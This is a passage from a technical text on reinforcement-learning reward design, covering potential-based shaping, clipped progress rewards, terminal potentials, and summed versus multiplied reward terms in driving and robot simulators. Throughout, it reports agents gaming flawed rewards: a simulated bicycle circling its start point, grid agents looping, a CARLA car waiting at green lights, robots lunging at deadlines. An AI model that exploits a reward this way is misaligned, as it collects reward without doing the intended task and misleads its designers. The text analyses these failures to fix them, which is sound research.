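The treatment of time-outs also changes how much risk is worth taking. The highway-env comparison assumed that nothing counts after 40 steps. If the algorithm bootstraps at the time limit, the cautious car's 0.67 per step continues indefinitely, for a discounted total of 66.7 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Fast driving adds 0.33 per step, so by the rule $g > pS$ it is worthwhile only if the chance of a crash is below 0.5% per step, less than a quarter of the earlier limit. With the raw reward the limit remains 50%, because a crash still forfeits no future reward for the cautious car.

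Treating a crash as a time-out is the opposite mistake. The SUMO project tried this as a fix, so that PPO would add its prediction of future losses after a collision. In principle, the agent can then no longer crash to replace a future worth −50 with one worth 0. But this also treats the car as if it simply drove on after the crash, losing only the crash penalty. *Reward Redesign* rejects the fix because it adds complexity and leaves the underlying incentive in place.

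Bootstrapping can also be wrong for a time-out. Rudin and colleagues gave a robot 6 seconds to reach a target. They removed bootstrapping because the deadline was part of the task and both the controller and the critic could observe the remaining time. Training then became more stable.

When an episode really ends at a deadline, nothing that happens afterwards affects the agent's reward. If the period in which the robot earned its target reward was too short, it learned to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment. In simulation the episode ended before the robot hit the ground, but a real robot would have crashed. The researchers set the period to one second, which was long enough that the robot had to stop at the target in a stable position.

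## When does a reward for progress pay an agent to go in circles?

ANYmal received its reward for reaching the target only in the last second of the episode. Over longer distances, an untrained agent would seldom earn such a reward, so many designers also reward the agent at every step for how much closer it has moved to its goal. If there is no penalty for moving away, the agent can repeatedly back off and earn the reward for covering the same distance again.

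### The bicycle experiment

A group at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen met this problem in the 1990s while training an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They first trained it to balance, as described in Randløv (1998), *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"). The agent observed the lean of the bicycle, the angle of the handlebars, and how fast both were changing. It chose a torque for the handlebars and a sideways shift of weight. Its only feedback was a punishment for falling. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides covered 7 metres. On average, the agent fell about 500 times before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

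Randløv's *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning* gives the reward for this task as −1 for a fall and 0 on every other step, and the length of a 1,000-second ride as 2.8 km. An indicator reward was enough here because an untrained rider falls constantly and so gets plenty of feedback, while a rider that has to find a distant place by chance gets almost none.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle while steering it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their explanation that the reward function rewarded this behaviour.

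### Potentials and the theorem of 1999

Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four positions with the goal at the right end. Each step gives a reward of -1, except the step into the goal, which gives 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 to the reward for each step to the right. Moving right then gives 2 and moving left still gives -1, so the agent gains 1 from each round trip and can repeat it forever if there is no time limit. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each step to the left, a round trip gives -2, the same as with the original rewards.

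In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved a general version of this repair. The designer gives every state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, for example minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, the shaping reward is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Under the theorem, every policy that is optimal with this extra reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa.

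The shortest proof adds up the discounted shaping rewards of one episode. If the agent starts in $s_0$, moves to $s_1$ and ends in $s_T$ after $T$ steps, the total is

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}\big(\gamma\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_{T-1})\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The potential of every intermediate state appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. The agent does not choose where it starts, so $-\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for all policies. The only other remaining term is $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$. It is zero if the episode terminates and the designer has set the potential of every terminal state to zero. If the episode never ends, the term tends to zero, provided that $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. In both cases shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so their ranking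 does not change. Without discounting, Klassen adds the condition that every policy must eventually end the episode.

Klassen's own proof works on single actions. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the best return the agent can get after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Shaping changes it to

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

The subtraction is the same for every action, so the best action stays the best. The identity also holds for the returns of suboptimal policies, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal. It can also help in choosing a potential. If $\Phi(s)$ equals the best return available from $s$, the best shaped return is zero everywhere, and the agent can find the right action by looking only at the next reward.

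The potential-based form is also necessary in a limited sense. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) state in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* that no other form can guarantee an unchanged optimum without further information about how the environment works and gives rewards. Potential-based shaping gives the same discounted total to any two routes of equal length between the same two states. If some other shaping reward gives one route 5 more than the other, it will reverse the agent's choice in any task whose own reward favours the other route by less than 5. A designer who knows the task can rule such cases out. For example, clipping the progress reward for a train on a one-way track is harmless because the train cannot go back.

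### What the clip adds

Let $d_t$ be the distance to the goal at step $t$. A clipped progress reward gives the agent $\max(d_t - d_{t+1},\, 0)$ on each step. On any closed loop, the agent approaches the goal by exactly as much as it retreats, so unclipped progress rewards sum to zero. Clipping sets the negative rewards for retreating to zero, so the total over the loop is half the sum of the absolute changes in distance.

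For a circle this is easy to work out. Suppose the agent drives at speed $v$ around a circle of radius $r$, and the goal lies outside it, at distance $D$ from the centre. The distance to the goal varies between $D - r$ and $D + r$. Each lap therefore earns $2r$, and it takes $2\pi r/v$ seconds, so the average reward per second is

$$\frac{2r}{2\pi r/v} = \frac{v}{\pi}.$$

The radius and the distance to the goal both cancel. If the goal lies inside the circle, the distance varies by only $2D$ and the average falls to $vD/(\pi r)$, which is zero for a circle centred on the goal.

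Suppose a car drives at 10 m/s, its goal is 100 metres away, and the time limit is 60 seconds. Driving straight to the goal earns 100 and ends the episode after 10 seconds. Circling earns 3.18 per second, or 191 by the time limit. Without discounting, circling earns more whenever the limit is longer than 31.4 seconds, which is $\pi$ times the length of the direct trip. The boat in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* also went around in circles, but it depended on targets that reappeared, which this car doesn't need.

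Driving directly away from the goal and directly back earns even more than circling, because the car collects $v$ per second for half the time, an average of $v/2$. Ignoring turning time, a car with 60 seconds available could drive 250 metres in the wrong direction, turn round and reach the goal just as time runs out, earning 350. A designer who checked only how often the car arrived would not notice the detour.

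The formula also suggests that the bicycle had not found its best option. If its reward was proportional to the distance gained, circling at 2.8 m/s earned about 0.89 per second, whether a lap took 45 seconds (at a radius of 20 metres) or 112 seconds (at 50 metres). Riding straight towards the goal would have earned 2.8 per second until the bicycle arrived. An agent that discounts later rewards, as Randløv's did in the balancing task, does better to ride most of the way first and then circle just short of the goal. The circles around the starting point were therefore probably a local optimum that earned a steady reward and may have been easier to learn than steering.

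Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested a clipped progress reward by training agents with PPO to cross a nine-by-nine grid in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. The agent must pass through a single opening in a wall or a line of lava, and stepping into the lava ends the episode with a task reward of zero. The agent can turn or move one cell forwards, sees only a small area around itself, and has 324 steps. Reaching the goal earns 1, minus a deduction for the time taken. The researchers divided the straight-line distance to the goal by its starting value, so the progress on a direct trip adds up to 1.

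Moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including the turns, and earns about 0.118. Repeating this forever at $\gamma = 0.99$ has a discounted value of about 2.0, while a direct 20-step trip is worth about 1.7, including both the task reward and the progress reward.

No agent learned either task in the 20 runs with the clipped reward. The trained agents looped in almost every test episode. In episodes that ran to the time limit, they collected 11.0 to 11.5 in progress rewards. Shuttling between two cells would have collected only about 6.4, so the agents had presumably found longer loops that waste fewer actions on turning. When the reward used the same distance in potential-based form, success rates over the whole of training averaged about 90% with the wall and 45% with the lava.

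### Three repairs

The simplest fix is to keep the negative part of the progress reward. A designer can also reward the agent only for the amount by which it reduces its smallest distance to the goal so far, or keep the clip and add a bonus for arriving. The table shows each fix applied to the car, with 60 seconds and no discounting. The car's circle is 100 metres around, the car starts at the point on it furthest from the goal, and the arrival bonus is 200.

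| Behaviour | Clipped progress | Unclipped progress | New best progress only | Clipped progress and arrival bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Six laps, never arriving | 191 | 0 | 32 | 191 |
| Five laps, then straight to the goal | 259 | 100 | 100 | 459 |
| 250 m away, then back to the goal | 350 | 100 | 100 | 550 |

Unclipped progress gives a total reward of 100 for reaching the goal by any route. With discounting, it isn't exactly potential-based, because the theorem requires $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ and this reward is $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. The difference is a penalty of $(1-\gamma)d$ per step, where $d$ is the remaining distance. This gives the agent a mild reason to hurry and seldom does harm.

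A floor on the total reward can undo this fix. If a designer added unclipped progress to legged_gym's reward and left the floor at zero, a retreat could lower the total reward by no more than the agent earned from the other terms on the same step.

Designers may clip progress because a good route can begin by leading away from the goal, as when a driver has to go back to reach a motorway junction. Measuring distance along the road instead of in a straight line removes most of these cases. Rewarding only progress beyond the agent's previous best handles the rest, because the agent gets no penalty for a detour and no reward for regaining old ground. The total reward can never exceed the starting distance, and a reward for the share of a route completed has a similar bound. As with one-time bonuses, however, the agent must be able to observe its best distance so far. Also, if it turns back a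 few metres from the goal, it loses only the small reward for those last metres.

How large must an arrival bonus be? In the example, a bonus above 91 makes driving straight to the goal better than circling for the full minute. But the car can circle for 50 seconds and still arrive, so without discounting no bonus is large enough to make the direct trip best. With discounting, let $c$ be the average reward per step from going round and $B$ the bonus. For a car next to the goal, waiting one more step earns $c$ and reduces the value of the bonus by $(1-\gamma)B$. It therefore goes in at once only if

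$$B > \frac{c}{1-\gamma}.$$

With one step per second and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bonus has to exceed 318 to stop the car from circling, and 500 if the car can shuttle straight back and forth. The bonus needed therefore depends on the discount factor and on the best loop available, which may be hard to know in advance. The designer doesn't need to know either of these if the reward keeps its negative part.

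An agent can still gain reward by going in circles when gains and losses are clipped at the same size. Suppose a designer limits rewarded progress to between −1 and 1 metre per step. A car that retreats 100 metres at 2 metres per step loses 50, then gains 100 by returning at 1 metre per step, for a net gain of 50. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, use a symmetric clip to train language-model agents, limiting each step's change in a progress potential to ±0.3 in most of their settings. They note that clipping can stop gains and losses from cancelling around a loop, and they do not claim that their reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

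### Terminal states and time limits

The proof requires the leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ to vanish, and in practice it often doesn't. Suppose the potential is the number of metres a car has completed, and the designer does not reset it at the end of an episode. Without discounting, a car that crashes after 80 metres gets a progress reward of 80, while a car that stops safely after 40 metres and stays there until time runs out gets 40. If the crash penalty is 10, the car that crashes still ends with 30 more total reward. Ordinary unclipped progress rewards have the same flaw, because a crash does not cancel the reward for the distance already covered.

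Setting the potential to zero in every terminal state fixes this. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trace this condition to Grześ's analysis of episodic tasks. The car then receives a shaping reward of $0 - 80 = -80$ on the step when it crashes, so its shaping rewards add up to zero. The same is true of a car that arrives, so the task's own reward has to make arriving better than crashing.

Time limits leave the same term behind. Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, examine when it matters. If the task is to reach a goal, shaping preserves the order of all policies that get there within the limit. For other tasks, they assume that rewards lie between 0 and $\bar R$ and potentials between 0 and $\Phi_{\max}$. The policy that is best without a time limit stays the best if the limit $H$ is long enough that

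$$\gamma^H\left(\Phi_{\max} + \frac{\bar R}{1-\gamma}\right) < \text{the gap in return between the best and second-best policies}.$$

With potentials up to 100, rewards up to 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, a gap of 10 requires about 300 steps and a gap of 1 about 530. A 20-second legged_gym episode has 1,000 steps, so the factor $\gamma^H$ is about 0.00004 at the end and the leftover potential hardly matters. In a 40-step highway-env episode with the same discount factor, $\gamma^H$ is 0.67, so a designer who added a potential there would in effect be rewarding the agent for where it was when the episode ended.

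Canonaco and colleagues set the potential of the last state to zero at a time limit too. If the agent meets the same state earlier in an episode, the state keeps its normal potential. This is right when the limit really ends the task. If the algorithm bootstraps at time-outs, the designer should leave the last potential alone, because the critic's prediction already contains it. The predicted return from the last state is its ordinary value $V(s_T)$ minus $\Phi(s_T)$, and

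$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) + \gamma^T\left(V(s_T) - \Phi(s_T)\right) = \gamma^T V(s_T).$$

The classical theorem also assumes a fixed potential, whereas many current methods revise their shaping rewards as the agent learns, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. A changing potential can still leave the best policy unchanged, but when the agent leaves a state, the reward function must subtract the same potential it counted when the agent arrived, so that the terms in between still cancel.

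### When a fatal step earns the largest reward

Setting terminal potentials to zero doesn't change which policy is best, but it can produce strange rewards while the agent is learning. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, it is negative everywhere except in terminal states. A step into any terminal state, even a fatal one, therefore raises the potential to zero and gives the agent a positive shaping reward.

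In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava world, the straight-line potential starts at −1. Halfway to the goal it is −0.5, so stepping into the lava there earns a shaping reward of 0.5. The best possible step towards the goal earns about 0.12. The discounted shaping rewards add up to 1 over the whole episode whether the agent ends up in the lava or reaches the goal. Only reaching the goal earns the task reward, so the best policy still avoids the lava.

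A trained critic would know that an agent halfway there can still collect about 0.5 in shaping rewards by carrying on. An untrained critic predicts roughly zero for every state, and compared with zero the lava looks attractive. Khabibullaev and Dandekar predicted that shaping would increase deaths early in training. These are the shares of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 of 3 million training steps:

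| Area the agent sees | No shaping | Shortest-path potential | Straight-line potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 cells | 22.5% | 28.9% | 53.3% |
| 5 × 5 cells | 18.7% | 43.0% | 58.2% |

The straight-line potential probably did worse because it doesn't account for the lava and rewards the agent for moving directly towards it. The shortest-path potential measures distance through the opening. In simulation the extra deaths only waste time, but for a robot learning on real hardware they could matter more than the final policy. A driving reward whose potential is minus the remaining distance would have the same feature, because a crash halfway would earn half the trip's progress in one step.

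Adding a constant to the potential can reverse the sign of this reward. In the grid world, a potential of 1 minus the scaled distance is positive, so a fatal step halfway earns −0.5. The reward for the last step into the goal also becomes negative, which weakens the signal for success. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that such a shift changes how well shaping works without changing the preferences that the potential expresses. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested a shift only in the world without lava, so its effect on deaths is unknown.

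They tried the shift there to fix a different failure. With the smaller view, 3 of the 10 runs with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned, although every run without shaping succeeded. A possible explanation is that an agent standing still at scaled distance $b$ receives $\gamma(-b) - (-b) = (1-\gamma)b$, a small positive reward on every step. In the failed runs, episodes that timed out collected an undiscounted total of 2.51 to 2.77, compared with 2.11 to 2.14 for episodes that reached the goal. The shift turned the reward for standing still into a penalty, but 2 of 10 runs still failed, and the cause is unknown.

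The theorem guarantees nothing about the speed of learning either. With lava and the larger view, the success rate averaged over training was about 57% without shaping, 84% with the shortest-path potential and 45% with the straight-line one. The drop from 57% to 45% could be chance, but the straight-line potential, which ignored the obstacle, clearly did not help. With an ordinary wall instead of lava and the same view, the unshaped agent averaged 89%, and neither potential improved on that.

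### Paying a walking robot for improvement

Locomotion rewards usually depend on the level of a quantity $\Phi$, such as how upright the body is, at every step. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares this direct form with the potential-based form on a running humanoid. The direct form gives $\Phi$ itself as the reward at each step, while the potential-based form rewards the improvement in $\Phi$ from the current state to the next.

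Only the direct form gives the robot an incentive to stand still. Suppose the posture term is 0.9 when the robot is upright, and $\gamma = 0.99$. In the direct form, standing forever earns a discounted total of 90, which works like a survival bonus. By the rule $g > pS$, a robot that would gain 1 per step from walking should try it only if its chance of falling is below 1.1% per step. In the potential-based form, a robot that straightens up from 0.5 to 0.9 earns 0.39 once, then loses 0.009 on every step it stays there. Its discounted total approaches −0.5, the same as if it had never straightened up, so the posture term gives it no reason to avoid the risk of walking.

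For the same reason, the potential-based form cannot express a lasting preference. The posture term can be a potential if the designer wants the robot upright only because that helps it learn to walk. But if the robot carries a tray of glasses, staying upright is part of the objective, and the reward must include it directly. The same applies to following the commanded speed, which is the robot's task.

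## What goes wrong when many terms are added or multiplied?

When a reward covers both a task and ongoing preferences, such as posture or comfort, the agent has to trade one against the other. If the terms are added, their weights determine how much of one offsets a loss in another, and badly chosen weights can let an agent earn more reward by committing a fault. Multiplying the terms prevents some of these trades, but it can leave an agent early in training with almost no reward to learn from.

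### Weights as exchange rates

When a reward adds two terms, $r = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2$, the agent does better by giving up one unit of $f_1$ whenever it gains more than $w_1/w_2$ units of $f_2$ in return. Doubling both weights leaves the best behaviour unchanged, because only their ratio matters. *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies* (2026), a study of merging traffic, therefore treats a larger weight on keeping up speed as equivalent to less emphasis on a safe distance.

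*Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* (2022) gives a reward for CARLA from which one can work out such rates. On each step the car earns its speed in metres per second, minus these penalties and two smaller ones for steering:

| Condition | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Collision | 200 |
| Speed above 8 m/s | 10 |
| Less than 8 m from the vehicle in front without firm braking | 10 |
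| More than 2 m from the lane centre | 1 |
| Each metre from the lane centre | 1 |
| Every step | 0.1 |

A car driving straight at 8 m/s in the middle of its lane earns 7.9 per step, so about 25 such steps make up for a collision penalty. The speeding penalty is an indicator, so it stays fixed while the reward for speed keeps growing. At 10 m/s the car earns −0.1, which is less than it gets for obeying the limit. Above 18 m/s it earns more than it gets for obeying the limit, if the road allows such speeds. At 19 m/s, for example, it earns 8.9.

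The designers kept the lane penalty small compared with the collision penalty so that the car can leave its lane to avoid a crash. They warn that too large a lane penalty can make the car wait for the episode to end. Suppose a car early in training drives at 5 m/s while 2.5 metres off centre. It earns 5 − 1 − 2.5 − 0.1 = 1.4 per step, compared with −0.1 for standing still in the middle of the lane. If the penalty for leaving the lane were 10 instead of 1, it would earn −7.6, less than it would by standing still.

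*DriveMind* (2025) reports similar behaviour in its comparison agents. Two agents whose rewards contained only penalties ended up at or near zero speed. Another reward, with large safety penalties, produced comfortable but often overly cautious driving.

Published weights can imply very different trade-offs between goals and collisions for the same task. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trains two driving networks that are identical except that one has a simple reward and the other a complex one. The coefficient for reaching the goal is 2 in both, but the collision coefficient is 0.5 in the simple reward and 3 in the complex one. Going by the coefficients alone, reaching one goal offsets four collisions under the simple reward and less than one under the complex reward.

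Small errors in the weights may do little harm. *Driving is a Game* (2025) used a summed reward in a planner that reasons about other drivers' responses, and found that changing the weights had only a minor effect on performance. Removing whole terms, especially the term for progress, hurt noticeably more. This makes sense if the planner chooses among a limited number of manoeuvres, because a change in weights then matters only if it changes which manoeuvre scores highest. The result covers only the weights tested, and a much larger change could still reverse the ranking.

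### Paying twice for one outcome

When two terms measure the same thing, their effects add up. The CARLA reward above penalises distance from the lane centre twice, with an indicator beyond 2 metres and with a term that grows by 1 per metre. A car 2.1 metres off centre loses 3.1 per step, of which only 1 comes from the indicator. A designer who checks only the indicator's weight would underestimate how strongly the reward discourages swerving.

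The same reward also penalises steering twice. One term is 5 times the square of the steering angle, and the other is 0.2 times the angle times the square of the speed. At an angle of 0.1 radians and a speed of 1 m/s, the penalties are 0.05 and 0.02. At 8 m/s, the first is still 0.05 but the second is 1.28. Halving the first weight would reduce the total steering penalty by more than a third at walking pace but by only 2% at normal speed.

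Overlapping terms can be useful. Here the indicator marks the lane's edge, and the distance term shows the agent which way to go. But the designer has to set the two weights together, and removing one term changes the total penalty for any behavior that other terms also penalize.

### Waiting at a green light

A more serious problem arises when a term rewards the agent for something it can do without carrying out the task. The best-documented driving case is Roach, a CARLA agent introduced in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (2021). Its reward follows a design from *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* (2019), in which hand-written rules calculate the car's desired speed, position and heading at every moment.

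The earlier reward, as *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) summarises it, is

$$r = \left(1 - \frac{|v_{\text{desired}} - v|}{40}\right) + 0.5\,r_{\text{position}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{heading}},$$

with speeds in kilometres per hour. The last two terms are zero when the car is in the middle of its lane and pointing the right way, and negative otherwise. The desired speed is 40 km/h on an open road and falls to zero as the car approaches a red light. The speed term then has these values:

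| Situation | Desired speed | Actual speed | Speed term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on an open road | 40 km/h | 40 km/h | 1 |
| Driving slowly on an open road | 40 km/h | 20 km/h | 0.5 |
| Standing at a red light | 0 km/h | 0 km/h | 1 |
| Standing at a green light | 40 km/h | 0 km/h | 0 |

A car stopped at a red light thus earns as much as one driving perfectly, which seems fair because stopping is correct. If the car stays stopped when the light turns green, it loses reward only until the light turns red again.

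In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) retrained Roach on a newer and harder version of CARLA and found that it sometimes learned to stand still. After about 2 million training steps, one agent stayed stopped at a green light. Traffic lights in CARLA often have long red phases and short green ones, so waiting gives a high reward, and a stationary car has little chance of hitting anything.

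How attractive is waiting? Suppose a light is green for 5 seconds and red for 20, the agent makes 10 decisions per second, and $\gamma = 0.99$. When the light turns green, waiting for good is worth

$$\frac{0.99^{50}\,(1 - 0.99^{200})}{(1-0.99)(1-0.99^{250})} \approx 57,$$

while driving perfectly for ever is worth 100. A less skilled driver might average 0.8 per step and have a chance $p$ of crashing on each step. Ignoring the small penalty for the crash itself, driving is worth $0.8/(0.01 + 0.99p)$. This exceeds 57 only if $p$ is below about 0.4%, or one crash in roughly 25 seconds. A beginner may well crash more often than that, so it does better to wait.

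Many of the agents eventually no longer waited at green lights, but Jaeger and colleagues report that the trained agents still approached them unusually slowly. In one example, the car slowed from 4 to 3 m/s before a green light, then accelerated to 5 m/s after passing it. The researchers suspect that the agent slowed down to increase its chance of catching the next red light.

The hand-written rules also limit how well the agent can drive. According to Roach's designers, the agent slows down for vehicles in neighbouring lanes on a motorway because the training code treats them as obstacles. A route planner chooses the lane in advance, and in the version Jaeger and colleagues describe, the episode ends if the car strays more than 3.5 metres from that lane. The car must therefore change lanes where the planned route does, even if another vehicle is in the way. It may have to stop on a fast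 road to let the vehicle pass, and it often collides instead.

### One adjustment after another

A designer can try to fix a fault like this by changing a weight or adding a term, but either change also alters other trade-offs between terms. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) describe a series of such changes in highway-env. They needed a competent driver for a study of hostile traffic and trained it with PPO.

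The first design rewarded the car for every second it moved forwards. The car learned to avoid collisions but drove too cautiously. A large reward for high speed then led it to accelerate constantly and crash soon after the start. With a smaller speed reward, it learned to change lanes to survive longer, but switched endlessly between two or three empty lanes. The final design added a bonus for the right-hand lane, and after some tuning the car drove reasonably.

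The last fault came from a tie rather than from badly weighted terms. The agent earned the same reward in either of two empty lanes, with no penalty for changing between them, so it had no reason to settle in one. The right-lane bonus broke the tie but created a new trade-off. In the final reward, the car receives 0.3 per step in the right-hand lane and 0.5 when it accelerates or drives at top speed. If a slow lorry blocks the right-hand lane, following it earns 0.3, and overtaking in another lane at top speed earns 0.5. A right-lane bonus above 0.5 would make it better to stay behind the lorry.

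Srinivasan and colleagues report these stages as observations and give no crash rates or lane-change counts for each one. The order of events still shows why tuning a sum can take several rounds, because the lane-changing fault could appear only once the car survived long enough.

### Multiplying instead of adding

Jaeger and colleagues propose a reward in which penalties scale down the agent's progress:

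$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod_i p_{t,i} - T.$$

Here $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completes on step $t$. Each $p_{t,i}$ is a penalty factor, equal to 1 if the car obeys a rule and lower if it doesn't. $T$ is a terminal penalty, which applies only on the last step. In CARLA the factors are:

| Rule | Factor when the car breaks it |
|---|---|
| Stay off pavements and oncoming lanes | 0 |
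| Stay near the lane centre (outside junctions) | Falls linearly from 1 at the centre to 0 at the lane marking |
| Obey the speed limit | Falls linearly from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it |
| Stay at least 1 second from a predicted collision | 0.5 |
| Stay within six comfort limits | Falls by 1/12 for each limit exceeded, to 0.5 |

More serious faults end the episode: collisions, leaving the road, running a red light or stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route, and standing still for more than 90 seconds. The penalty $T$ is 1 for a collision or running a red light and 0 for the rest. It is small so that an agent early in training isn't discouraged from driving at all.

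Suppose a car covers 0.1% of its route in one step while driving 4 km/h too fast and coming too close to a predicted collision. Its reward is $0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.025$. If it obeys every rule but stands still, its reward is zero, because progress multiplies the other terms. If the terms were added instead, a parked car could get a decent reward from good scores for comfort and position.

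The design follows three principles. First, the total reward is finite because the car can complete at most 100% of a route, so no loop can earn reward forever. Second, the reward specifies what the car should achieve but not how, so no rule-based planner has to calculate a desired speed. Third, the behaviour that earns the most reward should also score best on the benchmark's metric.

Under the first principle, a car gains nothing by standing at a red light, so it has no reason to wait for another one. Speeding doesn't increase the total either. A car that drives the whole route at 4 km/h over the limit earns 50 instead of 100, although discounting still gives it a mild reason to hurry.

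### How the two rewards performed

Jaeger and colleagues tested both rewards on 36 routes of 1 to 2 kilometres, each with 5 to 21 staged hazards. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty that shrinks with every infraction. They trained with PPO and varied the mini-batch size, the number of recorded steps that the algorithm averages over for each update. The scores, averaged over five training runs, were:

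| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach (sum) | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL (product) | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

The summed reward did better than the product with small mini-batches, probably because its rules specify a target speed and position at every moment, but it did worse with larger ones. The best results for each reward, 34 and 38, differ little compared with the variation between runs. The product's main advantage was that training still worked with large mini-batches, which makes it practical to run many simulators in parallel.

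The researchers used this to train for 300 million steps with a mini-batch size of 16,384. The score rose to 64 ± 2 over three runs, from 31 ± 7 for the same design at 10 million steps. The starting score was 31 rather than 38 because changes to the agent's input gave it a wider view but made the task harder to learn. A planner with hand-written rules for the individual hazards still scored higher, at 73. Roach was never trained for 300 million steps, so the difference between 34 and 64 reflects scale and other changes as well as the reward.

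GIGAFLOW, another recent driving system, still adds up its reward terms but does not fix their weights in advance. It trains one network on many random sets of weights, which the network receives as input, and the designers choose a set after training. Jaeger and colleagues point out that the network must therefore learn many ways of driving at once. GIGAFLOW needed 1 trillion training steps to score 93.8 on nuPlan, a simulator built from real traffic recordings, while their best agent reached 93.1 with 1 billion. But GIGAFLOW's simulator is much faster, so the two systems used a similar amount of computation in total.

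### What a product costs

When one factor is zero, the whole product is zero, so the reward no longer depends on the other terms. A CaRL agent on the pavement earns nothing whether it moves forwards or stands still, and however smoothly it drives. Jaeger and colleagues therefore keep a factor above zero if an agent early in training cannot avoid breaking the rule. Exceeding all six comfort limits, for instance, only halves the reward.

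Factors above zero can weaken each other too. The gain from improving one factor is proportional to the product of the rest:

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial p_i} = RC \prod_{j \ne i} p_j.$$

When a reward multiplies progress by four factors, raising one factor from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.1 times the progress if the other three are 1, but only 0.0125 times the progress if they are 0.5. An agent that scores low on every factor therefore gains the least reward from improving any one of them. In a sum, the gain from improving one term doesn't depend on the others.

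Penalties also have no effect while progress is zero, so a stationary car could turn its wheels wildly without losing reward. CaRL therefore keeps its comfort and near-collision factors in force for the next 500 steps, or 50 seconds, so that the car's behavior while stationary affects the reward for its later progress.

The same problem appears once the car has finished its route. Every nuPlan episode lasts 15 seconds, and a car that arrives early has nothing to gain or lose in the time left. Agents trained there drove aggressively and were less careful to avoid collisions. To correct this, Jaeger and colleagues added a survival bonus worth 60 of the 100 available points. A car that brakes and stays stopped can now collect those 60 points, so the bonus brings back some of the incentive to stand still. Driving is still worthwhile, because a safe trip earns 100 points and even a crash halfway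 leaves about 50.

The product also needs a base that is never negative. If a car earned −0.1 for rolling backwards, breaking a rule with a factor of 0.5 would raise its reward to −0.05.

Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *HumanoidBench*, a set of simulated tasks for humanoid robots, use a gentler form of multiplication for collisions. In a task where the robot has to walk through a forest of thin poles, its reward is

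$$r = \gamma_c \times (0.5 \cdot \text{stable} + 0.5 \cdot \text{speed}),$$

where $\gamma_c$ is 0.1 while the robot touches a pole and 1 otherwise. The other two terms lie between 0 and 1 and use tolerance functions, the softened indicators described earlier. A robot that walks perfectly loses 0.9 per step of contact, while one that earns only 0.2 loses 0.18. The remaining tenth keeps some reward for balance and speed during the contact, which a factor of zero would remove.

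This task's reward adds balance and speed, then multiplies the sum by the collision factor. If the speed term falls to zero at a standstill, a robot that stands upright without moving earns 0.5, half the maximum. A robot that walks perfectly but touches poles on a share $q$ of its steps earns $1 - 0.9q$ on average, so walking is better only if $q$ is below 56%. In the benchmark's ordinary walking task, Sferrazza and colleagues multiply balance by speed, so the motionless robot earns nothing. They also multiply by a penalty for effort, but this factor never falls below 0.8, so wasteful movement reduces the reward by at most a fifth.

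Most of the algorithms tested in the paper failed most of the tasks. The paper attributes this mainly to the large number of joints and sensor readings. It does not compare sums with products, so its results provide little evidence about which is easier to learn.

Current designs often combine addition and multiplication. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds four reward terms, but multiplies progress and speed by an indicator for driving in the correct direction. If that indicator is zero whenever the car reverses, the car loses no progress reward for backing up and can then be rewarded again for covering the same ground, as with clipped progress rewards.

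*CAR-VLA* (2026), a driving model that writes out its reasoning, multiplies its whole reward by 0 if the output breaks the required format and by 1 otherwise. Giving anything other than ten positions for the planned path, for example, breaks the format. An untrained model would struggle to earn any reward under this rule, but this one learned from examples before reinforcement learning, so it presumably gets the format right most of the time.

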